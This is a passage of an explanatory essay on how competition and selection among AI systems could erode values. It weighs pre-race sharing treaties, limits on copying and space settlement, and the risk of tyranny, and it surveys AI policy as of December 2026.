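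Even if the authority had perfect control over copying, firms could still order copies of whichever AIs earned them the most money. The authority would also have to limit the number of copies or favour values that reduce earnings, much as Bostrom's taxes and subsidies would.

### Deals made before anyone has won

Rivals may find it easiest to agree while nobody knows who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence. A country with a 20% chance of winning would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to the gamble.

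Suppose, for example, that a country values resources in proportion to the square root of their amount. A guaranteed fifth of everything is then worth about 45% as much to it as the whole, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 20%. A country with an 80% chance of winning everything also gains from a guaranteed 80% share, which is worth about 89% as much as the whole, compared with 80% for the gamble.

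Once one side has won, it has no reason to share, and it could be strong enough to ignore any outside penalty. This would be an extreme case of the commitment problem, so the promise to share must bind the winner in advance. The two countries might do this by building automated armies that could not break the treaty and letting each other verify this.

The deal also depends on both sides caring less about each extra gain as they get richer. An agent that values resources in proportion to their amount would be indifferent between the guarantee and the gamble, apart from any damage done by the race itself. Assadi points out that this declining interest in further gains is a feature of present human psychology, which could change. Competition might change it, because agents that never have enough tend to accumulate more. If so, such agreements should be easier to reach now than after a long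 period of selection.

Another early agreement could delay the race for space. Countries could ban probes from leaving the solar system until they have decided how to divide what lies beyond it. The ban would take effect before any colonists were too far away to stop, when Hanson thought a central government could still prevent the race. Early rules may also last, since the Outer Space Treaty has governed space for nearly 60 years with hardly any changes.

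### Letting AIs compete while people think

A different approach would let competition continue but keep it away from the decisions that matter most. AIs would earn money, build infrastructure and defend people, who would meanwhile take their time to learn, argue and work out what they wanted. This builds on Christiano's idea of flexible influence, which people can acquire first and decide how to use later. If the AIs did their job, someone who spent 20 years thinking would end up with about as much influence as someone who decided at once.

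The separation could break down in several ways:

- Rivals could manipulate the owners instead of fighting their AIs.
- An AI in a strange new situation might not be able to tell what its owner would want. It would have to ask, and the owner would have to decide in a hurry.
- AIs could launch space probes long before people had finished thinking. One supporter of the proposal puts the cost of delay at only about a billionth of the future's value per year, so waiting 1,000 years would lose a millionth. But a group that waited alone could lose nearby stars to groups that didn't, so this too would require an agreement.

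A critic objects that competition may be what keeps people's reasoning sound. The European Enlightenment's methods of reasoning spread partly through conquest and partly because other societies adopted them to avoid defeat or to match Europe's wealth. People also use their opinions to show loyalty or intelligence, so without competitors who could exploit their mistakes, their standards of argument might change as arbitrarily as fashions do.

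The supporter guesses that 10% of the future's value could be lost through mistakes in deliberation that the wisest people alive could avoid, and that competition might halve this loss. Another 10% could be lost through harder mistakes, most of which competition wouldn't fix. On these figures, competition would save only a little over 5% of the future's value. The critic thinks the total loss from bad deliberation could easily exceed 50%.

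Both sets of numbers are guesses, but the objection is reasonable. It supports some kinds of competition better than others. Scientists compete for recognition, and newspapers compete for readers, without anyone starving or losing a country. People could keep contests like these, which they set up on purpose, while protecting the losers' property and influence. But competition for attention also rewards propaganda, so it doesn't reliably improve people's thinking.

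### The dangers of restraint

Most of these remedies require somebody to stop others from becoming stronger. Carlsmith says this might include banning the creation of agents with locust-like values and limiting space settlement, reproduction, new technology and military power. He finds the prospect frightening and compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

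People who try to create a wise authority might get a tyranny instead. Bostrom warned that no outside state could correct such a tyranny. Assadi quotes Caplan's point that stagnation might help keep it in power, because avoiding all change is simpler than working out which changes are dangerous. Carlsmith also worries about a milder failure, in which the authority acts like a guild or monopoly, keeping newcomers out and ending discovery.

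Even a well-meaning authority would have to anticipate new inventions, conflicts among its own members and changes in its own values, while still leaving people free to learn and change their minds. Selection can act on many things at once, such as firms, ideas and computer programs, and it isn't clear which of these the authority would have to control. Carlsmith is unsure whether such control is possible. Restraint might leave a civilisation too weak to resist aliens that had never practised it, though he guesses that life is so rare that we may never meet any.

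Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on how bad a competitive future would be. Suppose a future under good control would be 90% as good as the best possible one, and tyranny would be worth nothing. If unrestrained competition would lead to a future 30% as good as the best, control is the better choice when it has more than a one-in-three chance of turning out well. If that future would be 60% as good, the chance has to be more than two in three. People who share Hanson's mild view of competition should therefore demand much better evidence than people who share Bostrom's fears before supporting a world government.

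The precautionary principle, which Müller and colleagues invoke, can't settle the choice between competition and control, because a permanent world tyranny is also among the worst outcomes. It is more useful for justifying narrow measures that give nobody much new power, such as the ban on releasing self-copying AIs that they and Boudry both support.

Assadi also doubts that an effort to prevent value erosion would achieve much. One way to measure a risk's tractability is by how many percentage points the best achievable effort would reduce it. Suppose an effort reduces the risk of value erosion from 30% to 28%. If it also makes global tyranny three percentage points more likely, and the two outcomes are equally bad, it does more harm than good. People who worry about value erosion also have reason to expect a small benefit. They tend to believe that competition shapes history more than anyone's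 decisions do, so they should doubt how much their own decisions can achieve.

This argument is stronger for most of the past than for the present. Early farmers could not coordinate across a continent, but modern governments could act together against CFCs. Assadi suggests that it may be more promising to promote coordination between independent countries than a world government.

### What governments were doing in December 2026

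Governments had so far concentrated on keeping AI safe and developers open about its risks. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
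- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these would limit copying or competition. The first would help keep AI domesticated, in Boudry's sense, but values could still erode even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. The first may also be hard to achieve. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

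Britain wants an international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces its own AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting for an agreement makes sense for rules that would put a country at a disadvantage if it adopted them alone, but less sense for rules that cost little to follow, such as a duty to report accidents.

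The United States may resist even a modest agreement, since President Donald Trump's administration generally opposes heavy regulation and centralised international control of AI. The G20 works by consensus and can't force its members to comply, so opposition from one large country could leave the compact weak.

Some US states have passed their own laws, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes two. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

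Both laws mainly require disclosure. Neither limits how many copies of an AI a developer can run, or requires the developer to preserve anything that competition might erode. Disclosure costs a large developer little, so a state can require it without driving the industry elsewhere. A limit on copying would cost far more, and Hanson's objection to regulation by a single country would apply fully.

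Disclosure could still make a later agreement easier, because countries that know more about one another's AIs have less reason to be suspicious. But the rules would have to cover different information from today's. Rana and Singh point out that many current frameworks deal with matters such as a system's intended use, its abilities and human oversight. They don't identify the point at which separate AI agents become a population that can evolve. Regulators would need records of how many copies exist and which versions they came from before they could enforce a limit on copying.
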